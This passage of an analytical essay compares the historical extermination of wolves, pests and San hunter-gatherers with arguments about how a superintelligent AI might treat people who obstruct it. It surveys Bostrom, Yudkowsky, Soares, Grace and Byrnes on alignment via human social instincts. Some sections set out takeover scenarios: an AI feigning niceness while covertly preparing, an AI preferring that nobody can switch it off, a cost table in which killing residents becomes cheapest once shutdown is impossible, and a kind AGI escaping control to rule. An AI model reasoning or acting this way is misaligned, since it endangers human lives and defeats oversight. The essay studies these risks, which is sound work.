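Ranchers generally favour taking wolves off the list, but the order did not excite them much. Bolster and Aldhous (2026), in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves*, point out that Trump had just lifted tariffs on imported beef, which hurt cattle owners far more than wolves do. McKean (2026), in *After Riling Cattle Ranchers, Trump Offers Up Wolf Delisting*, thinks the order may have little practical effect.

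Scientists disagree partly because they mean different things by recovery. Brian Roell, the large carnivore specialist at Michigan's wildlife agency, told MPR News that the Great Lakes wolf populations were secure. The federal target was a stable or growing number of wolves in Minnesota and a combined 100 in Michigan and Wisconsin, which now have nearly 2,000 between them. Wolf advocates reply that the targets were too low. Wolves may be safe in Michigan, but they occupy only a small part of their former range and are missing from most of the West.

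Adrian Treves, who runs a carnivore laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told NPR that scientists have agreed since 1999 that indiscriminate killing is damaging. That may be true for ecosystems, but studies conflict on whether killing wolves protects livestock.

*Feds move to return threatened grizzly bear management to the states* (Merzbach and Ouellet, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government moved to hand management of grizzly bears, another returning predator, to four western states, though without allowing hunting immediately. That month the government also ended the automatic protection of species in the lower, "threatened" category. If wolves were moved down to that category, they would therefore have only the safeguards that officials chose to write for them.

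### What keeps a cull from becoming an extermination

A cull needs a limit and someone able to enforce it. In February 2021, shortly after wolves lost federal protection, Wisconsin opened a hunt with a quota of 200. The state allotted 81 of those to the Ojibwe, Native American nations who regard the wolf as a brother and chose not to kill any, which left 119 for other hunters. Those hunters killed 218 wolves in less than three days, about a fifth of the state's population, before officials could close the season. A state court then blocked the next hunt, and a federal judge restored protection in 2022. Wisconsin's wolves have since recovered.

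Other limits apply where wolves have no federal protection. Idaho and Montana each agreed to keep at least 150 wolves and 15 breeding pairs, and the federal government can put the species back on the endangered species list if they fail. Hunters also can't scatter strychnine across the range as wolfers did in the 1870s. Wolves from neighbouring districts also replace those that die. A small, isolated population in southern Spain recently died out despite legal protection.

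Within these limits, some governments have brought back old methods. Idaho lets people kill wolves all year in much of the state, and hunters there can claim up to about $2,500 per dead wolf, effectively a bounty, from a private group that receives public money. In about 85 per cent of Wyoming, anyone may kill a wolf at any time without a licence, because the state is trying to eliminate wolves from that area. Wolves survive in Wyoming because different rules apply in the rest of the state.

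France has about 1,000 wolves and spends around €30 million a year on guard dogs, fences and extra shepherds to protect livestock from them, or about €30,000 per wolf. At 5 per cent interest, paying that every year indefinitely is equivalent to paying €600,000 today, far more than it costs to kill a wolf. A government interested only in saving money would get rid of all its wolves, provided Italy did the same, since France's wolves came from there. Instead, France lets people kill up to about a fifth of its wolves each year and pays to protect livestock from the rest, using money from taxpayers, most of whom own no sheep.

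The bill before the US Senate would bar courts from reviewing the decision to take wolves off the endangered species list, which would remove one of the limits on culling. State policy would then matter more. Idaho currently plans to cut its wolves from about 1,300 to about 500, a large cull that would still leave a breeding population.

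## The argument that people would be in the way of a powerful AI

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when *The Press* in Christchurch printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863. Half joking, he proposed that machines were evolving much faster than plants and animals and would one day rule the earth. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs were to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon*, published nine years later, an opponent of machines describes life as a well-kept domestic animal as "so dishonourable a future".

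Butler chose animals that people keep because they are useful, and left out the ones that farmers were trying to get rid of. Later writers have compared people to many other animals, and the motive for harm depends on the animal.

### Horses, ants, atoms and gorillas

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also wrote about farm animals in *Homo Deus*, but he had factory farms in mind. He suggested that anyone who wonders how superintelligent beings would treat people should look at how people treat less intelligent animals. The pigs and cows he describes suffer because people want meat and milk, so the motive is still to use the animals.

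Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compared people to horses. Miles reports his figures in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Owners had nothing against the horses, but they sold many of them to meatpackers because idle horses still had to be fed. Bostrom thinks the same might happen to people once AI can do their work.

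The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to illustrate this argument in his answers to questions from the public, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. This person has no grudge against ants and would have built the same dam if they weren't there, so the ants die as a side effect.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar scene on a larger scale. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, an AI covers the Earth with solar panels, reactors and launch sites, perhaps within days, and people die because they lose their habitat, as Louisiana's ivory-billed woodpeckers did.

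Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known remark on the subject, which doesn't mention animals. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes a later version, in which an AI that wants only to make paperclips sees each living person as an opportunity cost, meaning the paperclips it gives up by leaving that person alive.

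An AI that killed people for their atoms would be killing for use, as the Hudson's Bay Company killed beavers. The company spared some beavers so that they would breed, but the AI would have no reason to keep a breeding population of people, because carbon and iron are the same wherever they come from.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on the book's website includes a parable by Soares in which a new superintelligence burns people and the rest of the biosphere for fuel. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect". He added that the book's main analogy is with human evolution, so that analogy doesn't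 compare people to hunted animals.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan and China, came closest to comparing people with pests. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), written in 1989, he imagined that machines far more intelligent than people might run short of materials and remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. People would then be in the wolf's position, because they consume what somebody else wants. He added that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle, although they kill mosquitoes to be rid of them and cattle to eat them.

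In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, de Garis wrote that powerful AIs might come to see people as "grossly inferior pests" and wipe them out. He presented this as the main argument of people who oppose building such machines, and repeated it in much the same words in an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* De Garis himself thought it would be tragic not to build them. He expected the worst killing to come earlier, in a war between people who wanted the machines and people who did not.

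Calling people "inferior" adds little to this argument. People consider earthworms inferior but mostly leave them alone, because earthworms are not in their way. De Garis's own clearest example of extinction does not involve pests. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, Bayley quotes him imagining machines that get rid of oxygen because it is bad for their circuits, much as he kills bacteria by walking across a carpet. In that example the oxygen is the obstacle, and people die as a side effect.

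The comparison AI researchers now use most is with gorillas. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, and that people's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People have harmed gorillas by clearing their forests and hunting them for meat, but have also spent money protecting them, so the comparison is about who has power and doesn't depend on any particular motive.

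Bostrom also told Miles that an AI built to make paperclips would soon realize that it would do better with no humans around, because they might switch it off. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of his chapter on how an AI might take over, describes an AI that pretends to be nice while it prepares covertly, then acts openly. Ranchers did not face this kind of threat from the wolves they hunted, which could take calves but could not close down a ranch.

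### Choosing what to do about an obstacle

An agent can deal with people in its way by tolerating them, going around them, fencing them off, paying them to move, or killing them. Suppose an AGI wants to run a power line through a valley, and the thousand people who live there keep cutting down the pylons. The figures in this example are invented, and yearly costs are multiplied by twenty to give a single sum, which assumes 5 per cent interest.

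| Response | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Put up with the damage | $2 million a year | $40 million |
| Build a longer line round the valley | $25 million once | $25 million |
| Fence and guard the line | $5 million, then $0.5 million a year | $15 million |
| Pay the residents to stop | $10,000 each, once | $10 million |
| Kill the residents | $1 million, plus a 1 in 20 chance of a $2 billion loss | $101 million |

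The $2 billion is what the AGI would lose if other people found out and shut it down. As long as that is a serious risk, killing is by far the most expensive choice and paying is the cheapest. If nobody could shut the AGI down, killing would cost $1 million and become the cheapest choice.

The AGI could also have reason not to pay if it expected more trouble from the residents. If they asked for $10,000 each every year, the total would be $200 million, and the AGI would do better to build a fence. If they took the money and kept cutting down pylons, the AGI would have gained nothing by paying.

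This version of the argument assumes an AGI that is indifferent to people. It feels neither anger nor pity toward the people in its way and considers only the total cost of each response, including the cost of future trouble. It would therefore kill them whenever that was the cheapest response. A difference of one dollar would be enough to make it kill or spare a thousand people.

Ranchers who poisoned wolves were making roughly this comparison. Where governments now restrict the killing of wolves and help pay for guard dogs, the dogs are often the better choice.

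### Paying ants to leave

People who doubt that an AI would bargain with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, took this literally and asked why we don't.

She argues that ants could trade many useful services to people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks too small for a hand. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the crumbs dropped on the floor of a small cafeteria in a day, so $5 would pay for a day's sweeping. Her figures are rough, but a human cleaner charges much more, about $35 an hour.

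Ants could also trade by agreeing to leave a house, if they could understand the offer. If an exterminator charges $150 and a plate of honey in the garden costs $3, a householder who gets the ants to leave by offering them honey saves $147, and the ants get the honey and stay alive. Both sides would gain from any deal that costs the householder less than $150 and is worth more to the ants than the trouble of moving. Even a promise not to kill them would be worth accepting.

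The deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants, and perhaps also because an ant has too little memory to keep a promise. Grace concludes that the comparison fails here, since AI will be able to talk to people. She accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people can do eventually. But a creature with no skills can still be worth making a deal with if it will get out of the way when asked.

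Her argument counts against the idea that a more powerful being has to kill whatever is in its way, but it gives less assurance that people would do well from the bargain. The householder will pay the ants no more than it would cost to kill them. If a spray costs $4, the ants can get at most $4, and if killing them is free, they can expect nothing beyond their lives. The colony also needs somewhere to move to. San leaders who could speak to the farmers still had this problem, because the farmers already held the springs.

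Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, as the bounty in Hanoi did. An ant colony fed on honey grows, and other colonies learn that moving into a kitchen gets them honey. An AGI that paid every group of protesters would give people a reason to protest. Governments usually deal with this by paying people for land they already hold and refusing to pay trespassers, and an AGI could do the same.

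An AI far more intelligent than people might not be able to explain much to them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who are devoted to ants and have learned to communicate with them a little. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus destroys the colonies. The paper is about how people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligence, not whether it would trade with them, but the example suggests that people would understand a message like "leave the valley." A treaty covering things that people cannot understand would be much harder to agree on, and people would have no way to check whether the AI was keeping it.

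### Why an indifferent AI might still kill everyone

Soares wrote a reply, partly to Grace, in which he grants that the AI is not hostile and argues that people die anyway.

Soares's first reason is resources. He argues that an AI could take energy from both the sun and life on Earth, though people often expect it to leave the Earth alone because the sun holds vastly more. Burning the biosphere would be worthwhile if it yielded more energy than it took to collect, however much energy there was elsewhere. And if the AI built structures round the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

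Trade would protect people from a powerful AI less than one might expect from economics textbooks. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can write 100 programs or bake 100 loaves, while a baker can write one program or bake ten loaves. To bake a loaf, the AGI gives up one program and the baker gives up a tenth of a program. If the AGI trades five programs for ten loaves, it saves the time it would take to write five programs, and the baker gets five programs for an hour in which he could have written one.

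But this argument compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and leaves out robbery. If the land and electricity that keep the baker alive could run machines that write 50 programs an hour, the AGI would gain ten times as much by taking them as by trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. The post adds that the trading partners in Ricardo's theory own themselves. If the ruler of England had conquered Portugal and told everyone there what to produce, he would still have wanted an efficient division of work, but whether it was good for the Portuguese would have depended on his preferences.

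Soares goes further and says that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. That may be true in principle, but unlike the argument from land and electricity, it depends on technology that nobody has.

His argument from resources does depend on an AI that always wants more. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also by Grace, accepts that many goals would lead an agent to want control of everything, but makes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. When Miles asked about an AI told to make only 100 paperclips a day for ten days, Bostrom replied that it would still want to be as sure as possible of having done so. It would therefore prefer that nobody could switch it off, and might build a planet-sized machine to recount the paperclips. This is convincing for an AI that always tries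 to become more certain, but one that stopped when it was 99 per cent sure would have no reason to build the machine.

Soares's second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The people themselves might not threaten the first, but the second could. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

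This is the strongest form of the obstruction argument because it applies even to people who aren't blocking anything yet. Stock farmers gave the same reason for killing hunter-gatherers' children. It also undermines Grace's bargain. Residents of a valley can sell their consent to a power line, and nothing more is needed from them once it is built. But people who promised never to build another AI would have to keep that promise forever, and the AI would have to either trust all of them or watch them.

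Watching people might take little effort, however. Building a superintelligence takes factories, power stations and many chips, which are easier to find than wolves. An AI that confiscated them would stop people from building a rival without killing anybody. People who live far from any industry would not even need to be stopped. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on a website about AI risk, accepts that an AI might ignore remote groups because they pose no threat, but warns that the side effects of its industry would still reach them. Soares's argument about rivals is therefore a good reason to expect an indifferent AI to take power away from people. It is a reason to expect the AI to kill everyone only if disarming people takes more effort than killing them, or if the AI also wants their land.

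### Jellyfish, plankton and the case for coexistence

The examples of bees and gelada monkeys, useful animals that survive, come from an essay by Kiel Brennan-Marquez. He thinks an AI with goals unlike ours would probably not try to wipe people out. He argues that when powerful and weaker creatures want different things, one of three things nearly always happens: they cooperate, as people do with bees; they avoid each other, as swimmers do with jellyfish; or the stronger ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

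He gives an economic reason for avoidance. Destroying an opponent gets more expensive the longer it goes on, because the survivors hide, resist and retaliate. Criminal gangs and large companies therefore tend to divide a market instead of fighting to the end.

His most interesting claim is that greater ability does not by itself make extermination more likely. If people invented a device that killed whole schools of jellyfish at once, they might use it to exterminate jellyfish. But the same technology might let each diver kill only the jellyfish in front of him, and then nobody would bother with the rest. Similarly, an AI that could easily kill people could also easily find its energy somewhere else. Its choice would depend on which option took less effort, and greater power makes both easier.

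Brennan-Marquez is right that power alone doesn't settle the question, but power doesn't necessarily make killing and protection easier to the same degree. Strychnine made wolves cheap to kill long before electric fencing made livestock cheap to protect. Killing also doesn't always get harder as fewer animals remain, as the release of sterile screwworm flies showed.

His count of peaceful cases is also misleading. The sea species that people ignore far outnumber the mammals they have fought, but plankton have never been in a farmer's way. The relevant comparison is with animals that obstructed people who were able to kill them, such as the warrah and the Hokkaido wolf, both of which people exterminated. People live alongside coyotes largely because they failed to exterminate them, and an AI much more capable than the Biological Survey might succeed.

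Another LessWrong post, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, draws the opposite lesson from history, that a more intelligent and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds the place to suit itself and leaves the earlier inhabitants no say in what happens. This fits the record better than Brennan-Marquez's three arrangements do. But a species can lose its say without becoming extinct, as gorillas have. Brennan-Marquez allows that an AI might keep people much as people keep Bengal cats, and thinks this would not be a catastrophe. Butler offered the same comfort in 1863, and his character in *Erewhon* rejected it.

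### How much concern would be enough

Soares points out that there are still horses, although hardly anybody needs one for work, because some people like having them around. He accepts that an AI that liked having people around would not kill them. In the valley example, once nobody can shut the AGI down, killing the residents saves $9 million compared with paying them, or $9,000 per resident, so an AGI that valued each life at even $10,000 would pay them.

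A small amount of concern could thus protect people wherever the alternatives to killing them require little sacrifice from the AGI. It would protect them less if they were living on something the AGI valued very highly, or if leaving them alive meant a real chance that a rival would emerge.

Soares doubts that anyone will make an AI care even a little about people, because he thinks that making such care last as the AI becomes more capable is almost as hard as making it share human values altogether. Researchers who hope to build human social instincts into an AGI are proposing a way to make it care about people, so their AGI would not be the indifferent AI that this argument assumes.

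## Whether human social instincts would protect people who obstruct an AGI

Neuroscientists do not understand compassion in any detail, so nobody can yet say how an AGI with human compassion would treat people in its way. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works at the research organisation Astera, has proposed a hypothesis about how compassion works. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he is confident about the general layout of the brain but calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has not identified the brain cells responsible. His theory is still worth describing because it tries to explain both why people care about each other and why they so often fail to.

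### A circuit for compassion and spite

Drives are inborn, but people learn nearly everything they know about the world. Nobody is born knowing what a spider is, or what it means for a sister to lose her job, so an inborn drive can't refer to either. Byrnes thinks genes can only build crude detectors, such as one that reacts to small skittering shapes and others that react to human faces, voices and ways of walking. The brain then learns what tends to go with each reaction, so people feel uneasy when told there is a spider behind them, and can feel for a friend who is not in the room.

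On this theory, sympathy takes four steps.

1. You notice or think of another person, and the detectors respond.
2. For a fraction of a second, your brain ignores how your own body feels.
3. Any feeling that comes up in that moment is therefore one you associate with the other person. If she has just lost a game, it is probably disappointment.
4. The inborn part of the brain, which holds no information about games but does respond to disappointment, makes you feel good or bad.

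In Byrnes's model, your reaction to another person's feelings depends on where you place her on a scale from friend to enemy. If you see her as a friend, her pleasure feels good to you and her distress feels bad, and if you see her as an enemy, these reactions are reversed. At the enemy end of the scale, you want to attack her. Your reaction is also stronger or weaker depending on how important she is to you. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally, but your boss's bad mood will bother you more.

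*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of reward, depending on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | She is not thinking about you | She is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| You see a friend | *Sympathy*: you want her to be happy | *Approval*: you want her to think well of you |
| You see an enemy | *Schadenfreude*: you want her to suffer | *Provocation*: you want to pick a fight |

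Byrnes thinks the circuit that produces sympathy also makes people want approval, because you respond strongly to anyone who looks at you or tries to get your attention, and that person's feelings at that moment are probably about you. Imagining what your friends would think also produces some of the same reward. He believes this is how people come to follow social norms when they are alone, and to take pride in their own character.

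Whether social instincts protect people who are in somebody's way depends a lot on how the brain sorts friends from enemies. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how it does this. He suggests that you come to see someone who brings you good things, such as food when you are hungry, as a friend, and that you may come to see someone you associate with bad things as an enemy. If he is right, obstruction alone could turn sympathy into spite. Neighbours who kept cutting your power line would start to feel like enemies, even if you had liked them before.

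### How sympathy fails

Byrnes lists five ways a person with normal instincts can feel no sympathy for someone who is suffering. He does not apply the list to predators or colonial frontiers, so matching it to those cases below is an interpretation, not a test of his theory.

1. *Not attending.* You feel nothing for someone you aren't thinking about. Government hunters left poisoned carcasses on the range and never found most of the coyotes they believed they had killed.
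2. *Not seeing a person.* You may think of someone as a kind of automaton, or notice only a deformity. In 1805 a magistrate reported that Cape farmers thought a heathen was not really human.
3. *Seeing an enemy.* The friend-or-enemy setting flips. Sparrman wrote that a colonist would chase a San more furiously than a wolf.
4. *Seeing someone unimportant.* You feel some sympathy, but very little. The judge who investigated the treatment of the Selk'nam took no statement from any of them.
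5. *Believing they are fine.* You respond to how the person seems to be doing, which may be wrong. Cape masters called the San children they held "apprentices", as though captivity were a training.

People also have a motive to let sympathy fail. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and looking away is usually an easier way to end that feeling than helping. Byrnes thinks people talk themselves into all five failures for this reason. He finds it harder to explain why anyone ever keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His answers are that people enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that they have other drives, such as love.

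If he is right, contempt for the victims should often follow a conflict of interest instead of causing it. The Griqua are a good example, because once they were raising cattle for sale, they turned on hunter-gatherers. The federal predator agency may be another, since it told its staff to write "removal" instead of "kill" while its hunters went on killing coyotes. But it may have been more concerned with the public's feelings than its staff's.

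The theory can explain too much. Its five ways for sympathy to fail, with a motive for each, could account for almost any cruelty, and the approval reward could account for almost any kindness, so historical examples can't test it well. Byrnes next plans to check whether differences in the strength of a few inborn drives can explain what psychologists already know about differences in personality, which would be a better test.

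### What a machine might inherit

In July 2026 Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which considers what would happen if engineers put these rewards into an AGI. He imagines that somebody has discovered how the brain learns and built a powerful machine that lies and cheats with no concern for people. The builders ask him what reward function to write. He would start from sympathy and approval, though he thinks people in this situation would probably go extinct whatever he said.

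#### Sympathy without respect

Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would not be enough to protect people. An AGI that only wanted people to feel pleasure and avoid pain might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Or it might kill them all and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most bliss. Anyone who refused the drip would be in its way, so its sympathy would create the conflict. People sometimes feel a weaker form of the same impulse, such as wishing they could slip a cure for sadness into an unhappy friend's drink. Their desire for approval usually restrains them, because they take pride in respecting what other people want.

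Sympathy for some can also be a reason to kill others. Suppose the power line through the valley would prevent 2,000 deaths in a distant city, and the thousand residents keep cutting it down. An AGI that simply added up lives would kill the residents if it had no other way to get the power through. People often kill pests out of sympathy for other creatures. Crews poisoned the rats on South Georgia to protect its seabirds, and the main reason Kaebnick's group gave for wiping out the screwworm was the suffering of the animals it eats.

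Byrnes worries that an AGI's sympathy might slowly overcome the restraint that comes from wanting approval. An AGI that wanted universal bliss and also wanted to follow social norms could gradually shift the norms until people accepted being drugged into bliss. He has an imaginary optimist reply that an AGI proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. The optimist adds that overwhelming sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should work. Byrnes now thinks the problem is solvable in principle. But the argument about strength is weak, because an AGI with middling sympathy might neglect some people and drug others, just as meat cooked at a middling temperature can be burnt outside and raw inside.

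#### The wrong moral circle

An AGI's sympathy might also extend to the wrong things. People's detectors reliably respond to their families and not to bacteria, but people vary on the cases in between. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay or making new friends. Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, people in the Near East reacted to lifelike statues as if they were alive, which would explain why they fed and dressed their idols.

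An AGI might feel as little for people as people feel for bacteria if its moral circle left them out. An AGI whose circle included teddy bears might take resources that people need and spend them on the toys' welfare. A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested that an AGI might instead care about everyone, but much less about people who are remote from it.

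An AGI that cared less about more distant people could still kill them when doing so saved enough money. In the valley, killing the residents saved the AGI $9,000 each compared with paying them. Suppose it valued the lives of its own operators at $10 million each, and a tenth as much at each further remove. Other people in their country might then count for $1 million, allies for $100,000, people in neutral countries for $10,000 and people in hostile ones for $1,000. The AGI would pay residents of a neutral country but kill residents of a hostile one, even though it cared somewhat about both.

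#### Good conduct and the chance of being caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether approval would still restrain an AGI that had nothing to fear from people. He presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, each representing part of his own thinking.

The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might be found out. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. That picture comes to mind only because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so being caught would seem as absurd as "a static spinning spherical octagon". On this view, the desire for approval makes people cooperate when they have similar power and can shame one another. An AGI that wanted to be admired might do better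 by brainwashing people into adoring it.

The optimist replies that approval also gives people pride, which doesn't need a real audience. Some people try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes also says he dislikes being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind it, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest and correct than about what others think.

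The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and shame. People deteriorate in isolation, and many deteriorate when they have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also hopes that engineers could find and adjust whatever makes people need this contact.

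Byrnes believes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if an AGI acquires them in the right way. In a comment on his essay *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has "strong concerns" that the approval reward won't work on an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

The frontier record mostly supports the pessimist. On the Cape frontier, official commandos killed far fewer San after the British governor threatened to prosecute farmers who attacked them. Before that, farmers rode in commandos with their friends and neighbours, so wanting their approval was a reason to join in. But some people held to their principles and suffered for it. The government later dismissed Louis Anthing, the magistrate who reported the massacres in Bushmanland.

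An AGI that behaved well only because it might be caught would be hard to recognise in advance. In the valley, a calculating AGI and a decent one would both pay the residents while there was a risk of being shut down. Their behaviour would differ only once that risk had gone, when it would be too late to correct the calculating one.

#### Kindness that costs nothing

The detectors behind human social instincts also respond to appealing animals. Byrnes would leave out this response and tune the AGI to care only about people. The AGI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he says they mostly do "when it's costless".

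People's treatment of wolves and crop pests shows that they are kind to animals mainly when it costs them little. Ranchers whose calves were at risk asked for poison, while voters with no calves came to favour protection. People will accept a small cost if it is spread widely enough. France, for example, spends less than 50 cents per person a year on protecting livestock from wolves. An AGI that deferred to people would probably keep wolves where most people wanted them and exterminate screwworms if people asked.

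An AGI that cared about people only as much as a typical voter cares about wolves would tolerate them as long as it could easily accommodate them. If people blocked something it badly wanted, it would treat them the way sheep farmers treat wolves.

### Changing the instincts

Engineers would not have to copy human instincts exactly, and Byrnes has suggested several changes. Each would remove some of the reasons people have had for extermination.

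#### Leaving out spite

Byrnes would leave out the hostile rewards by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend." He isn't worried that such an AGI would be too meek to stand up to a bully, because it would feel sympathy for the victims and could work out how to help them.

However, Byrnes's theory is that people detect others' feelings by briefly having them, so an AGI that never felt spite might misread it in a person. He thinks engineers might have to include a very small amount, perhaps only during training, unless they find another solution. The reader who raised the issue of distance also doubts that the friendly and hostile instincts can be separated. He suspects that whatever produces one will tend to produce the other, and that separating them will be harder in a more capable system.

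If the change worked, it would prevent killing from hatred, and perhaps some of the commandos' extra cruelty. But it would have saved few wolves, because the men who poisoned them did it for skins or wages, or to protect calves, and didn't need to hate wolves to do so.

The example of the bully also shows how an AGI without spite could still harm people. San raiders killed herdsmen, and the farmers who rode out against them could say they were protecting other herdsmen. An AGI could reason the same way about saboteurs who cut off a hospital's electricity, and might kill them to protect the patients even though it would feel sorry for them.

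#### Tuning sympathy to people

Programmers can already detect human speech and faces with ordinary machine learning. Byrnes would use such detectors to trigger the AGI's sympathy, and would probably also reward it for paying attention to people. The AGI could learn about people from YouTube videos and conversation. Its programmers could choose whose approval it wanted, whereas parents can't choose this for their teenagers. The AGI would also need to recognize what people were feeling, and nobody yet has a complete account of human emotions on which to base that ability.

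One answer to the objection that people killed wolves is that wolves may have triggered people's social detectors too weakly. An AGI with detectors tuned to people would not have this problem, and it would also be less likely to overlook people altogether.

But the Cape farmers had detectors tuned to people, presumably good ones, and they still killed San parents while bringing up San children in their houses. So an AGI that detected people as well as humans do could still kill those it considered dangerous or unimportant, or whose loss it thought worthwhile. Engineers would have to do better than evolution did, in particular by stopping the AGI from reasoning its way out of sympathy when sympathy conflicted with its other goals.

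#### Pride in honesty

Byrnes is most hopeful about building an AGI that takes pride in telling the truth. He describes two ways people come to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who love wine and want them to admire him. Or he may love the taste first, then come to admire others who love it, and so become proud of being one of them.

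Byrnes distrusts the first way for an AGI. If it wants the approval of Hugh, who values honesty, Hugh will approve whenever it seems honest, even when it has fooled him, so it will learn to seem honest. Byrnes prefers the second way. He would make confusion unpleasant to the AGI and understanding delightful, and hope that it came to admire people who explain things clearly and to take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. He admits he doesn't fully understand the mechanism, and has his pessimist call it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan".

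The result would be something like a stubborn, truth-loving nerd. It would read everything, work out what people should do about dangerous AI, and tell them. Byrnes says this is his favourite plan because every other plan he can think of seems worse, though he hates it and expects it to fail.

An AGI that truly valued honesty would not befriend people while secretly preparing to get rid of them, which rules out one of the most dangerous scenarios. If it also only gave advice, it would have few projects for people to obstruct. But it could be honest without being kind, just as the Biological Survey was open about killing wolves.

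The AGI also might not be content to give advice. Byrnes points out that if it cared too little about the future, it would not work on the right problems, and if it cared too much, it would escape and take charge. He thinks a level of concern in between would avoid both problems because some people seem to have it, but those people have never had a realistic chance of taking charge.

#### What indifference leaves open

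All of these changes assume that the social rewards work at all. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how Byrnes expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to behave if they don't. An AI that learns from rewards and plans ahead searches for whatever actions score best. If its programmers reward it for making a person happy, it will look for the surest way to do that, which may be to drug the person by force. Byrnes says evolution avoided this in humans by giving them social instincts.

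Removing spite from such an AGI would make no difference, since it has none. It would also have no pride to appeal to, and it would use its face detectors to find people without caring what happened to them. Killing was the easiest choice for this AGI once nobody could shut it down. Only working sympathy or pride would prevent that choice, and the strength of both varies from person to person.

### Other builders

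Even a completely successful design would protect people only from the AGI built with it. Byrnes assumes that once one group can build a brain-like AGI, others will be able to within two years, and perhaps within months. He says that most of the groups he knows of are committed to publishing their ideas and code, and that most dismiss the danger of extinction or think they have an easy solution. His own employer, Astera, is among those trying to build such a machine, and he writes that his colleagues there do not all agree with him about the risk.

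If ten groups each build an AGI, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of giving it social instincts that work, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35 per cent. If one ruthless AGI could do irreparable harm, nine kind ones would help only if they could stop it. Byrnes therefore thinks that building a safe AGI that cures cancer would not remove this danger, because others will soon build more AGIs. The safe one would have to make the world able to withstand a ruthless AGI, or prevent anyone from building one.

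This would put a kind AGI in conflict with people. Because it cared about everybody else, it would want to stop them from building dangerous rivals, and some would refuse. Byrnes considers letting an AGI deal with the problem by itself. He expects it would almost certainly escape human control and make itself ruler of the world, and he hopes it would rule benevolently and later give up power. He slightly prefers an AGI that only gives advice, although he doubts people would take the advice in time.

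A kind AGI would presumably disarm people instead of killing them, since confiscating chips and factories might be enough. But Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AGI would need far less computing power than most people think. If a few ordinary machines would do, the last people building a rival could be as hard to find as the last wolves, and the AGI would have to watch almost everyone. An AGI that valued people's lives but not their privacy or freedom might do that without hesitation, leaving people alive but with no say in the matter.

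### How far the history applies

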